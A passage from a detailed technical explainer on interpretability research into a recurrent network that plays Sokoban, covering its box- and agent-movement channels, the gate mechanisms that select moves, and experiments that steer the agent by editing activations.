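| Box-movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent-movement, GNA and PNA together | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| No label | 40.3% | 15.5% |

Adding the future features to the regression helps most with the box-movement channels, where it more than triples the correlation. It adds only six points for the entity channels, as expected for channels that mark where things are now. This contrast is the best evidence here that the labels reflect a real difference between the channels. If the future features improved every channel by the same amount, they might only be giving the regression more freedom.

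The baseline is a little stronger than the paper's text suggests. Correlations from present features average slightly above 20% for box-movement and combined channels and far above 20% for entity channels, while the text puts them below 20% for all channels. This discrepancy hardly affects the argument about box channels.

Individual channels also vary widely around these averages. The best box-movement channel, L1H27 (left), reaches 85.8%, and the worst, L2H15 (right), only 36.4%. In the agent row, the 10 agent-movement channels average 54.8% and the four GNA channels average 37.7%, which lowers the row's overall average.

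A GNA channel can be labeled correctly and still have a poor correlation. L2H28, the GNA channel for up, reaches only 15.4%, even though the next-action channels predict the next move almost perfectly. The form of the regression must be part of the reason. A GNA channel marks the agent's square if the next move is in the channel's direction, so two conditions must hold at once. The regression can add one contribution for "the agent is here" and another for "the next move is up", but it cannot make one depend on the other.

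### What the middling correlations leave open

Regression explains less than half of the variance in a typical box-movement or combined channel. The share explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 66.4%, typical of box-movement channels, corresponds to about 44% of the variance. For a combined channel at its group's average, the share is 23%.

Taufeeque and colleagues reply that the correlations are lower bounds. The features are all yes-or-no, while a plan builds up gradually. If the network's plan starts to form around pushing a box right and then changes to pushing it down, the box-right channel will be active for a while on squares where no push to the right ever happens, and that activity adds to the regression's error. The features also don't distinguish a push two steps away from one 40 steps away, although some channels mainly represent one or the other.

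These are good reasons to expect a low score even when a label is right, but they do not show that the unexplained part of a channel also encodes the plan. The researchers' notes record other content in some channels. L0H14, a box-down channel, sometimes also marks squares where the agent will move right. L1H9 rises steadily during an episode on the outer walls, where nothing can move, as a timer would. One square of L2H25 stays negative for the first half of an episode and then climbs. Both L1H9 and L2H25 count as combined path channels.

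The groups are also less distinct than the counts suggest. L1H2 and L1H23 are in the combined group, although their notes mention only boxes that will move left. L2H17 is in the same group, although it mainly marks targets, and its correlation of 94.8%, the highest in the group, raises the average. The census lists L1H14 as a box-down channel for distant pushes, but the note for that channel ends in a question mark.

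The regression supports the distinction between combined and unlabelled channels even less, because adding the future features raises the average correlation by about 25 points in both groups. Some unlabelled channels fit quite well, such as L1H3 at 68.3%, while L0H27 reaches only 9.2%. At least some of the 21 probably carry part of the plan in a form that nobody has recognised. The notes on L0H12, for example, mention very faint traces of boxes' future horizontal moves. So 59 is better read as the number of channels where the researchers could see a path than as an exact count of those that hold one.

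The paper also gives mixed accounts of how much the unlabelled channels matter. The appendix describes them as not very useful, but the main text reports that they are sometimes important and seem to become relevant on harder levels. Channels labelled outside the path groups can also matter. According to the notes, ablating L1H10, an entity channel, changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels.

Another weakness of hand labelling is that the people who proposed the labels also judged whether they fitted. A different team might group the channels differently, especially the combined ones. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues end their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by asking whether the network could be a test case for automating this kind of work. An automatic method would at least apply the same rule to every channel, and researchers could run it on networks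 from other training runs.

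## Box-movement channels for near and distant pushes

Twenty of the 59 path channels concern only boxes, and each represents pushes in one direction. Taufeeque and colleagues define a high activation on a square to mean that when a box is on that square, it will move in the channel's direction. The square may well be empty at the moment, in which case the activation concerns a box that has yet to arrive and doesn't identify which one.

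Together, the channels work like a table with one entry per square, giving the next push for any box on that square. One entry can be too few when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, for instance one to the right now and another down later. The network handles this with separate channels for pushes in the near future and pushes further off.

### The twenty channels

| Direction | Short-term channels | Long-term channels |
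|---|---|---|
| Up | L0H13, L2H6 | L0H24 |
| Down | L0H2, L1H17, L1H19 | L0H14, L0H20, L1H14 |
| Left | L0H31, L1H11, L1H27, L2H20 | L0H23 |
| Right | L0H9, L0H17, L1H13, L2H15 | L1H15, L2H9 |

Every direction has at least one channel of each kind. Four of the seven long-term channels are in layer 0, two are in layer 1, and one is in layer 2, whose output determines the next move.

L1H17 is a typical short-term channel. L0H14 has the same alignment and sign, but according to the researchers' notes, it marks pushes further in advance than the other box-down channels. Its marks fade as those channels begin to mark the same pushes.

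L1H15 is more specialised. It marks pushes to the right that end on a target, and its activity increases towards the target. According to the notes, it is especially active when a box is to the left of a target. That push could be the next move, so a "long-term" channel can also represent nearby pushes.

The regression that tested the channel labels ignores timing, and it fits the long-term and short-term channels about equally well. Its predictions have an average correlation of about 69% with the seven long-term channels and about 65% with the 13 short-term ones. The difference between the two kinds appears only when the pushes are sorted by how far away they are.

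### Accuracy by distance

Taufeeque and colleagues computed each channel's AUC for moves at different distances in the future. For example, a box-down channel's AUC at 20 steps measures how well the channel picks out the squares from which a box will be pushed down 20 steps later.

The short-term channels have a high AUC for pushes up to about 10 steps ahead, and the long-term channels for later pushes, up to the end of the episode. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues add that the long-term channels predict near moves less well than the short-term ones.

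L0H14's weaker performance on near pushes suggests that its marks disappear as the push approaches, because a channel that marked every square a box would ever leave downwards should do well at every distance. The researchers also saw the marks disappear when they watched the channel. Similarly, the combined path channel L2H13 marks distant pushes to the right, among other things, and those marks fade five to ten moves before the box goes right.

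The long-term channels are also the most likely source of the 50-step predictions that Taufeeque and colleagues got from their box probe in 2024, although that probe had access to every channel.

A channel with a high AUC can still mark the wrong squares. Suppose a box will leave exactly one of the 64 playable squares downwards in 20 steps, and a channel has an AUC of 0.95 for such pushes. On average, the channel will be more active at about three of the other 63 squares than at the correct one. Some of these may be squares on the same route that the box leaves slightly earlier or later. The curves are good evidence that the channels cover different periods, but they don't show that the exact time of a push can be read from a channel.

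### Two boxes that need the same square

Suppose box A is at (3, 3), with its target two squares to the right at (3, 5). Box B is directly above it at (2, 3), with its target at (5, 3). The agent starts to the left of A, at (3, 2). It moves right twice, which puts A on its target. It then goes up, up and left to get above B, and moves down three times to push B onto its target.

The agent pushes box A right from (3, 3) on move 1 and box B down from the same square on move 7. Before the agent starts, the network therefore needs both "right" and "down" on (3, 3). The three channels that matter most here all line up with the board. The table shows the activity each should have on that square if the network plans this solution.

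| Moment | L0H9, short-term right | L0H14, long-term down | L1H17, short-term down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before move 1 | active | active | quiet |
| After move 1 | quiet | fading | active |
| After move 7 | quiet | quiet | quiet |

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how "down" gets from L0H14 into L1H17 by calculating how much each channel adds to or subtracts from the gates of L1H17. They averaged these contributions over squares from which a box moved right at step 0 and a box moved down at some later step.

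Before the first push, L0H14 already contributes to the output gate o of L1H17. But L0H9 makes a large negative contribution to j, the gate that controls how much new content enters the cell state. This keeps j close to zero, so almost nothing enters and L1H17 stays inactive on that square.

The researchers' simplified version of the gate equations makes the effect easy to calculate. They replace what remains of the old cell state with its average, μ, which gives

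$$
h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)
$$

For illustration, let μ be 0 and let i and o both be 0.9, ignoring the channel's sign. If L0H9 lowers the sum for j to −4, j and h are both about 0.02. If the sum rises to 2 once L0H9 is inactive, j becomes 0.88 and h becomes 0.59. Since i and o are the same in both cases, j alone can control whether the downward push enters L1H17.

After the first push, the network receives a new observation with the agent on (3, 3). Input from the encoder then cancels the "right" mark there, because that push is over. L0H9 no longer suppresses j, and "down" appears in L1H17. The signal comes partly from L0H14 and partly from L0H2, another short-term down channel in the layer below.

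L0H14 can hold "down" throughout because only the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other. If this suppression also affected the long-term channels, the planned push to the right would weaken the record of the later push, and the network might have to work out B's route again after moving A.

In this example, the downward push from (3, 3) is seven moves away, near enough for a short-term channel. L1H17 could already mark (2, 3) and (4, 3), which B leaves on moves 6 and 8, with a gap between them at (3, 3). The conflict with "right", not the distance, therefore keeps "down" out of L1H17 at (3, 3).

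Conflicts can't fully explain the division, though. Many squares on a planned route carry only one push, and the short-term channels still predict best within about 10 steps. Something else must limit how far ahead they predict, and suppression by L0H9 doesn't explain that limit.

The handover also works differently for upward pushes. After a box first leaves a square in one direction, long-term activity for a later push in another direction falls if that later push is down, left or right, but not if it is up. This fits the researchers' observation that marks in L0H24, the only long-term up channel, stay after the short-term channels start to mark the same pushes. The network seems to copy the upward mark to the short-term channels without clearing the original. This probably does little harm, since long-term channels do not take part in the suppression, but it makes L0H24 alone a poor guide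 to whether an upward push is near.

The gate analysis covers a push to the right followed by a push down. For the other directions, the evidence is curves of the channels' activity around the first push. These are consistent with the same explanation for left and partly for up, but they don't show which gate is responsible. Averaging over many squares could also hide cases where the transfer fails or happens late.

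Even so, the example shows that the network stores a second push as well as the first for at least some squares. The probing results had not settled this.

### Why there are several channels for each direction

Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons why the network has several channels per direction. One is that different channels store near and distant pushes. The AUC curves support this directly, and the transfer from L0H14 to L1H17 shows how this division helps the network.

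The other reason is speed. A kernel in the recurrent layers reaches only one square in each direction. If only one layer had a box-right channel, that channel could extend its own path by one square per tick, or three squares per step. With a box-right channel in every layer, each layer could add a square to the path from the previous layer, so the path could grow by up to nine squares per step, more than the width of the playable area.

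The evidence for this second reason is mainly the architecture and the channels' locations. Left and right have box-movement channels in all three layers, which fits this explanation, but layer 1 has no box-up channel and layer 2 has no box-down channel. Combined path channels may fill these gaps, since L1H8 carries some near upward pushes and L2H18 carries pushes down and left. A more direct test would be to disable the path channels in one layer and measure how much more slowly plans grow.

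Neither reason explains all of the duplication. Four pairs of channels share a direction, a time range and a layer:

- L0H14 and L0H20 (long-term down)
- L1H17 and L1H19 (short-term down)
- L1H11 and L1H27 (short-term left)
- L0H9 and L0H17 (short-term right)

In the researchers' list of offsets, one channel in each pair sits one row higher than the other. A 3×3 kernel that reads both channels covers four rows of the board instead of three, so the pairs might help information travel slightly further at each layer. With only four pairs, the consistent one-row difference could easily be a coincidence. Some channels also differ in what else they carry. L0H9, for instance, responds to the agent's near downward moves as well as to pushes to the right. Some channels may also be plain duplicates that training produced and did not penalize.

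### What a map of directions leaves out

The box-movement channels give a direction for each square, without any ordered list of moves. Whether that counts as a whole plan depends on the definition. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, but their test for whether a network represents one is more lenient. It requires a simple model m, such as a linear probe, that can recover each action from two inputs:

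$$
a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)
$$

Here z_t is the network's current state, a_k is the agent's action at a later step k, and s_k is the game state at that step. A map of directions suits this test because s_k already includes the positions of the agent and the boxes. If the agent is to the left of a box and the map has "right" on the box's square, the next action is probably "right".

However, working out s_k in advance also requires the order of the moves, which the map lacks. The split between short-term and long-term channels gives a rough order, as it does for the two pushes from (3, 3). But if the agent will move two boxes along separate routes within the next 10 steps, both routes can appear in the short-term channels together, with nothing to show which comes first.

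Some information about the order must be available elsewhere in the network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find the next box, which reached an F1 of 74.2%, and another to find the next target to receive a box, which reached only 54.3%. According to the notes on individual channels, L0H1, a combined path channel, marks lines from boxes to targets, and these lines become active when the agent comes close to the box. Perhaps the network partly determines the order as it goes along, by favouring boxes near the agent, and does not store a complete order at the start.

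The map doesn't explicitly pair boxes with targets either. An observer has to follow the marks from each box to find its target, and if two routes join, both can lead to the same one. In one medium training level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on one target. It pushes the first box on, takes it off to make room for the second, and starts again. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, in which a planner that handles its goals one at a time undoes one to achieve another. They found that such cases were rare and that the network usually handles dependencies between boxes correctly. They did not trace this failure to the path channels, so the lack of explicit pairs is only one possible cause.

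Two boxes may also pass through a corridor in the same direction. One "right" mark then describes both pushes from a given square, but the network clears a short-term mark after the first push. It could restore the mark from a long-term channel or rebuild the second box's route from scratch. The two-box example doesn't show which it does, because its pushes go in different directions.

The agent also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which can save walking. Taufeeque and colleagues list this among the behaviours they cannot yet explain, because they don't know how the network decides when to switch.

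## Agent-movement channels and the choice of the next action

The network can move a box only by moving the agent, so it has to turn its map of pushes into a path for the agent and then find the next move on that path. Ten agent-movement channels hold the path. Each is active on squares that the agent will leave in one particular direction.

### The ten channels

| Direction | Walking moves only | Other agent-movement channels | GNA | PNA |
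|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | L0H18, L1H5 | L1H29 | L2H28 | L2H29 |
| Down | L0H10 | L1H18 | L2H4 | L2H8 |
| Left | none | L2H31 | L2H23 | L2H27 |
| Right | L1H28 | L1H21, L2H5, L2H21 | L2H26 | L2H3 |

Taufeeque and colleagues' longer channel list has 18 agent channels: five for up, four for down, three for left and six for right. These include one GNA and one PNA channel per direction. The count of ten excludes them because they are not path channels.

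Four of the ten agent-movement channels mark only moves that the agent makes without pushing a box, which the researchers' notes call "agent-exclusive" moves. One of them, L0H10, is negative where the agent will walk down and positive where it will walk up. According to the notes, L1H21, L1H29 and L2H31 also mark pushes. Only one agent-movement channel is dedicated to left, but combined path channels such as L0H28 and L1H0 also represent some of the agent's moves to the left.

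L2H21 is the only long-term channel among the ten agent-movement channels, while seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term. Perhaps storing the agent's moves far in advance is of little use, because they depend on where the boxes will be by then and which one the agent will push next.

The notes describe L2H5 differently from the rest, as marking squares that the agent will *enter* while moving right, which is how Bush and colleagues defined Agent Approach Direction. But the notes and the regression place L2H5's activity on the same square. In the notes, it is one square up and one square left of the square that the agent enters. In the regression, it is one square up from the square that the agent leaves. If the agent moves right from (4, 1) to (4, 2), both give (3, 1).

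Marking the square the agent leaves makes the next move easier to choose, because that move is stored on the agent's own square. If each square instead stored the direction from which the agent enters it, the network would have to check the four squares around the agent.

### How a push becomes a move

To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it and move down, so a box-down mark on one square should come with an agent-down mark on the square above. L1H18 (agent down) gets this mark from L1H17 (box down) on the square below. Both channels are aligned with the board, so the kernel only has to shift the mark up by one square.

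In the earlier example, a box goes down from (2, 2) to (4, 2) and then right to (4, 4). The box-down marks on (2, 2) and (3, 2) are copied to agent-down marks on (1, 2) and (2, 2). Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate this copying only for down, but if the channels for right work the same way, the box-right marks on (4, 2) and (4, 3) are copied to agent-right marks on (4, 1) and (4, 2). These agent marks account for four of the agent's six moves.

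The copy also turns L1H17's negative marks into positive ones, through the i and o gates. The table shows all four gates of L1H18:

| Gate | Sign of kernel weight | Effect of a strongly negative L1H17 |
|---|---|---|
| i (new content) | positive | i is negative |
| j (how much content enters) | negative | j is close to 1 |
| f (how much old content stays) | negative | f is close to 1 |
| o (output) | positive | o is negative |

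For illustration, let L1H17 be −0.8 on the square below. Let the weights be 2 for i and o and −2 for j and f, and ignore all other inputs and the old cell state. Then i and o are both tanh(−1.6) ≈ −0.92, and j is σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83, which gives

$$
c \approx -0.92 \times 0.83 \approx -0.77, \qquad h \approx -0.92 \times \tanh(-0.77) \approx 0.59
$$

The negative weight into j makes the copy respond mainly to pushes that the network plans. L1H17 might be positive where the network has rejected a push, and h would still be positive there because i and o have the same sign as each other. But when L1H17 is +0.8, j falls to 0.17 and h to 0.14.

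The kernels also have weights of the opposite sign on the two lower corners, on either side of the square L1H18 reads. If a box could go down either of two parallel routes, these weights help the network pick one for the agent. They presumably also weaken the copy when two boxes side by side both have to go down.

L1H17 and L1H18 are in the same layer, so L1H18 reads L1H17's values from the previous tick. Along this connection, the agent's path is always one tick behind the box's route.

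### The walk between pushes

The copied marks leave gaps wherever the agent walks without pushing. In the example, the agent is on (3, 2) after the second push and has to reach (4, 1), to the left of the box. It needs "left" on (3, 2) and "down" on (3, 1), and neither can be copied from a box mark.

The agent-movement channels have their own plan-extension kernels, which carry a mark from one square to the next, both forwards and backwards along the path. They can therefore fill a gap in the plan by extending a walk forwards from the agent and backwards from the square where a push will start. The extension stops at boxes and at the agent's square. If it didn't stop at boxes, a planned walk could run into a box and push it.

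The agent kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues show extend paths in straight lines. The walk in the example turns twice, so it would also need kernels that pass a mark from one direction's channel to another's, like those of the box channels. One combined path channel, L0H16, may help with detours where the agent has to go down, right and up, since according to the notes it has a strongly negative square in that case.

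The need to build each walk separately may be why the agent paths that Bush and colleagues drew went wrong mostly on walking moves.

### Finding the move on the agent's square

The agent-movement channels may contain many marks at once, but only a mark on the agent's own square is relevant to the next move. The GNA channels have to select that mark.

Some gates of the GNA channels receive the difference between agent-movement and box-movement channels. The table shows the effect of this subtraction in the example before the first move, with every mark set to 1 for simplicity.

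| Square | Agent down | Box down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), agent's square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2), box's square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Along a straight run of pushes, the agent's marks sit one square behind the box's, so subtracting the box's marks from the agent's cancels everything except the two ends. The positive end is the square where the agent stands. If the network first shifted the box marks up by one square, all the pushes would cancel, leaving only the moves the agent makes without pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the gates extract both the next push and these agent-only moves.

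Subtraction alone is not enough here, because (3, 1) also keeps its mark, since the agent will walk down from there later. The network therefore also uses the agent's location, which it gets from L2H27, the PNA channel for left. At the first tick of a step, L2H27 is negative on the agent's square and positive on squares above and to the left of it. By the third tick, the channel represents the move "left".

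This location signal raises the forget gate of all four GNA channels on the agent's square. To counteract this, the agent-movement channels for each direction make a negative contribution to the GNA channels for the other three. A simplified version of the sum for the forget gate of direction d is

$$
z_f^{(d)} \approx \alpha\,p + \beta\,m_d - \gamma \sum_{d' \neq d} m_{d'} - \kappa
$$

Here p is 1 on the agent's square and 0 elsewhere, m_d is the agent-movement mark for direction d, and the Greek letters are positive constants. Suppose α, β and γ are 4 and κ is 6. If the agent's square has a "down" mark, the forget gate there is σ(2) ≈ 0.88 for down and σ(−6) ≈ 0.002 for each other direction. On a square with a "down" mark but no agent, the gate for down is σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. The gate for a direction is wide open only on a square that has both the agent and a mark for that direction. The regression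 in the channel census could not express this combination.

An open forget gate lets activity accumulate. If the old cell state and the new content are both 0.5, the new cell state is 0.94 with a gate of 0.88, but only 0.56 with a gate of 0.12. The GNA channels are the only place where Taufeeque and colleagues found the forget gate important.

This is consistent with the ablation in which replacing the forget gate with its average reduced performance by less than 3%. The ablation affected only the first tick of each step, and the GNA channels select the next move at the second, so it left this part of the mechanism mostly intact.

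L2H21 also contributes negatively to L2H26, the GNA channel for moves to the right, which removes squares that the agent will leave only much later. The GNA channels still seem to mark more than the agent's square, since the paper's longer list describes them as covering the next few moves. Weaker marks further along the path should do little harm if the mark on the agent's square is the strongest.

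### One downward move, tick by tick

Taufeeque and colleagues trace this process for a single move, at step 3 of a level, when the agent goes down.

| Tick | What happens |
|---|---|
| First | The new observation arrives, and L2H27 marks the agent's location. |
| Second | The difference between the agent-down and box-down channels of layer 1 leaves activity only on the agent's square. Together with the location from L2H27, it opens the forget gate of L2H4, the GNA channel for down. The cell state builds up there, and L2H4 becomes strongly active on that square. |
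| Third | The pooled activity of L2H4 reaches every square, and L2H8, the PNA channel for down, becomes active over the whole board. The output network reads it and selects "down". |

The architecture explains this timing. The GNA and PNA channels are all in the last layer, which receives its own hidden state and pooled values from the previous tick. L2H27's pattern from the first tick can therefore affect the GNA channels only at the second tick, and their pooled activity can reach the PNA channels only at the third, which is the last tick of the step.

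The pooling relies on the maximum, which suits a signal on a single square. One active square out of 100 can set a channel's maximum by itself, but it barely changes the mean.

Pooling also simplifies what the output network has to learn, because that network has separate weights for every square. If it read the GNA channels directly, it would have to learn to recognize "down" separately for each square where the agent might be. A PNA channel gives it the same signal on every square, which also let the researchers replace the output network with a simple readout on larger boards.

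The traced example covers only one move in one direction, so other moves may rely on the gates in different proportions. Editing the GNA and PNA channels almost always changes what the agent does, which is stronger evidence that these channels control the next move.

It is less certain that all information reaches these channels through the planned path. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the action only through the short-term path channels, several of which predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. But a high AUC shows only that those channels contain the next move, so an unlabelled channel could still feed a GNA channel directly.

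After the move, the network has to delete the mark that the agent just followed, or it could send the agent the same way when it next crosses that square. As with box marks, the encoder cancels the mark when the next observation arrives, by adding activity of the opposite sign. A used agent mark is on the square the agent just left, whereas a used box mark is on the agent's current square, so the kernel for agent marks presumably has to reach one square further back.

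### What decides which box to push

None of this explains how the network chooses a box. The network can hold routes for several boxes at once, and the copying kernels can create agent marks for all of them. If paths to two boxes leave the agent's square in different directions, the GNA channels favour the stronger mark, but Taufeeque and colleagues have not worked out what makes one path stronger.

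A box that the agent is already pushing in a straight line seems to have an advantage, because the agent is directly behind it and the copied mark for the next push is on the agent's own square. But this advantage can't always be decisive, because the agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through, a behavior that Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain.

One possible explanation is that the network picks the nearest push, because agent marks spread one square at a time and a short walk connects to the agent before a long one does. This would tend to save distance, but it can't fully explain the choice, because the nearest box is often the wrong one to push first and the network usually gets the order right.

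The network contains some information about the order of the boxes. According to the notes, L2H6, a box-up channel, sometimes marks the next target. The next-box probe from the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues also predicts the next box fairly well, but using it to alter the activations changed the agent's action as intended in only 5.5% of cases on average. The network may therefore choose a box in some other way, and the probe may detect only a by-product of that choice.

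Small changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make the network choose a different plan, even when the best plan stays the same.

The agent can change direction partway along a path even when there is only one box. In a test level from the 2024 paper with two equally good paths, it took three steps to the right, returned to its starting square and went left instead. The GNA channels select the move again at every step, so nothing in the mechanism described here would make the agent finish a walk it has started. The researchers did not trace this change of direction to individual channels.

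## Whether changing the channels changes what the agent does

So far, the explanation of how a stored path becomes a move is based mostly on the network's activations and weights. If it is right, the agent should follow a different path when one is written into the network, and should play worse when its stored paths are erased. Both research groups first wrote paths into their own networks using vectors from their probes. FAR.AI's researchers later edited the channels directly and erased the memory of whole groups of channels.

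### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long path. In *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short or a long route. The researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so each set provides fewer than 200 independent tests.

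To make the network represent answer k at a square, the researchers add the probe's weights for that answer, w_k, to the 32 cell-state numbers g there:

$$
g' = g + w_k
$$

Adding w_k to the activations always raises the probe's score for k by the squared length of w_k. It changes the agent's behaviour only if the rest of the network also responds to the added vector.

In each intervention, the researchers add the "never" vector to every square of the short route at every step. They also add a single direction vector at the start of the long route, either on the first square the agent would step onto or on the square where the box starts. They stop adding the direction vector once the agent or the box has made that move. The edits therefore supply only the first move of the long route, and the network has to compute the rest. An attempt succeeds only if the agent solves the level by the long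 route.

For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table shows average success rates over five trained and five untrained probes.

| Levels and vectors | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
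| Box-Shortcut, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors outperform the random ones in every case, but the random ones do surprisingly well. Their results vary widely. In the third layer on Agent-Shortcut levels, they average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With only five sets of vectors, this means at least one random set sent the agent the long way in about 69% of levels or more. Because there are only two routes, almost any disturbance along the short one might make the agent take the other. The third layer on Box-Shortcut levels gives the clearest result, because random vectors almost never work there and trained ones work four times out of five. The first layer on the same levels gives the weakest result.

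Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits and the number of marked squares on the long route. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones made success less likely, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range. Marking more squares made success more likely when the edits were weak and less likely when they were strong.

Leaving out the "never" marks lowered success in both kinds of level, but much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The researchers suggest that the network plans the agent's walks mainly by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance when planning box routes. The larger drop also means that the high scores for the agent depend heavily on an edit that closes the short path, and less on the arrow that opens the long one.

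The researchers also drew the plans that a probe decoded after four steps of editing, and these showed the long route. On the edited squares this is circular, because they had just added the same probe's vectors there. The arrows further along the route are more informative, because they added no vectors to those squares.

### Edits that help the agent

A disturbance can easily make an agent play worse, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better. In their 200 *Cutoff* levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent tends to push the first box straight onto the near target, which permanently blocks the corridor. It solves none of these levels without thinking steps, but solves most of them when given enough.

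The researchers tried to replace the thinking steps with one or two arrows. One edit marks the corridor entrance with the direction the agent would move to enter it. Another marks the first box with a push that would move it out of the way. They repeated the edits at every tick until the box moved. With suitable edit strengths, the agent solved levels that it otherwise always failed.

In the second layer, the agent arrow was very effective, while the box arrow did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the second layer or on the way to the third. If so, an agent arrow at the entrance in the second layer would come early enough to signal that the box must not go there, but in the third layer it would come too late. This inference is reasonable,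 but they did not trace the computation.

### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tried adding a fixed multiple of the probe's weights in FAR.AI's network, but the agent began to choose random moves. They therefore looked for the smallest change that would raise the probe's output to a chosen level α.

Let h be the activations that the probe reads and p its weights for the desired answer, so that its output is p · h, ignoring a constant. Suppose this output has to rise by an amount r. A change δ raises it by p · δ, which can never exceed the length of p times the length of δ and reaches that limit only when δ points in the same direction as p. The shortest sufficient change therefore lies along p and has length r/‖p‖. If the output is already at α or above, no change is necessary. Together, this gives

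$$
h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\; p
$$

For example, if p is (3, 4), the output is 1, and α is 11, then the output has to rise by 10. The edit adds 10/25 of p, or (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Any other change that raises the output by 10 is longer.

The formula is designed only to raise the score for one answer, so α has to be high enough for that score to exceed the others. But if α is too high, the agent again moves at random. The researchers tried a range of values and reported the best one for each probe. They edited the network at every step on states from medium validation levels and checked whether the agent then did what the edit was meant to make it do.

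Two scores measure how much changing the channels changes what the agent does. The *average* effect averages over every attempt to make the agent do something other than what it was going to do. For directions, each data point has three alternatives. The *best-case* effect counts a data point as a success if at least one of its alternatives works.

| Probe | Average | Best-case | Three independent tries |
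|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 43.7% | 77.8% | 82% |
| Agent directions | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case score because some edits call for bad moves. They noticed that the network would not push a box against a wall if the box could then never reach a target, even when the edit called for that push. The average counts each such case as a failure of the probe, although the network may have avoided the push because it was a bad move. Some pushes are also physically impossible because the agent cannot reach the side of the box it would have to push from.

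This is a good reason not to expect an average of 100%, but the rise from 43.7% to 77.8% doesn't confirm it, because at least one of three tries will succeed more often than a single try, whatever causes the failures. The last column of the table shows the result if every alternative had the average chance of success, independently of the others. For boxes, this is 1 − (1 − 0.437)³ ≈ 82%. All four best-case scores are close to the values in this column. The scores are compatible with the deadlock explanation, but the evidence for it comes from the researchers' observations of the agent. A more direct test would exclude the pushes that a solver identifies as fatal and recompute the average.

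### Why the two teams disagree about the agent

Edits with the agent probe worked in over 90% of Bush and colleagues' levels and in 7.1% of Taufeeque and colleagues' attempts. The teams' agent labels differ slightly, but their tests differ much more.

In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has not yet reached a box and both paths lead to the same place, so the choice affects only the agent's own route. Taufeeque and colleagues sampled states from whole episodes. In many of those states, the agent is behind a box it is about to push, and the box's planned route already determines the agent's next move. An agent arrow in another direction then competes with the box plan.

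Taufeeque and colleagues tested this idea in hand-built levels. One is the level with two equally good paths, where the agent turns back partway if there is no intervention. When they used the agent probe to mark one path, on the first step only, the agent committed to it. In a similar level with two equally good routes for a box, the agent probe had no effect, but the box probe made the agent commit. They conclude that the network relies mainly on the box directions and uses the agent directions when the box directions don't determine the next move. This fits the copying of box marks into agent marks, since the network can copy the unedited box marks over any edited agent marks.

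The scoring also differs. Bush and colleagues count a whole level as one success if the agent takes the other of two routes, and random vectors produce this result about 30% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues require a particular direction. The edits differ as well, since Bush and colleagues also block the short path with "never" marks, while Taufeeque and colleagues only add support for one answer. These differences could account for much of the gap in scores even if the two networks worked identically, so the gap is poor evidence that the networks work differently.

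In both networks, edits seem to influence the planning process without taking it over. In an almost empty level, FAR.AI's researchers used the box probe to edit in a roundabout route during the first four steps. The agent followed this route until the edits stopped, then switched to one with fewer turns. In most cases, the agent switched to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing in a worse one. A single edit is enough to decide between equally good paths, but the researchers had to repeat the edit to keep the agent on a bad one.

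### Editing the channels themselves

For the path-channel work, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels directly instead of using probe vectors. They multiplied a channel's activation by a constant, added another constant, or did both, depending on the channel's label. Across 10,000 steps from Boxoban levels, they counted how often they could make the agent take a different move from the one it had chosen. This is the best-case score again. The last two rows are their figures for the earlier probes.

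| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action (PNA) channels | 99.7 ± 0.2% |
| Grid-next-action (GNA) channels | 98.9 ± 0.4% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1% |
| Box probe | 82.5 ± 2.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7 ± 0.7% |

The output network reads the PNA channels directly, so a strong enough "left" in them should produce a move to the left. The PNA score does little more than check that connection. The GNA channels are one stage further back, and their score confirms that a direction written there passes through the pooling and becomes the move. Both scores give little evidence about plans, because these channels hold only the next move.

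The box-movement score is more impressive because an edit to the box-movement channels affects a move only through the agent-movement and GNA channels.

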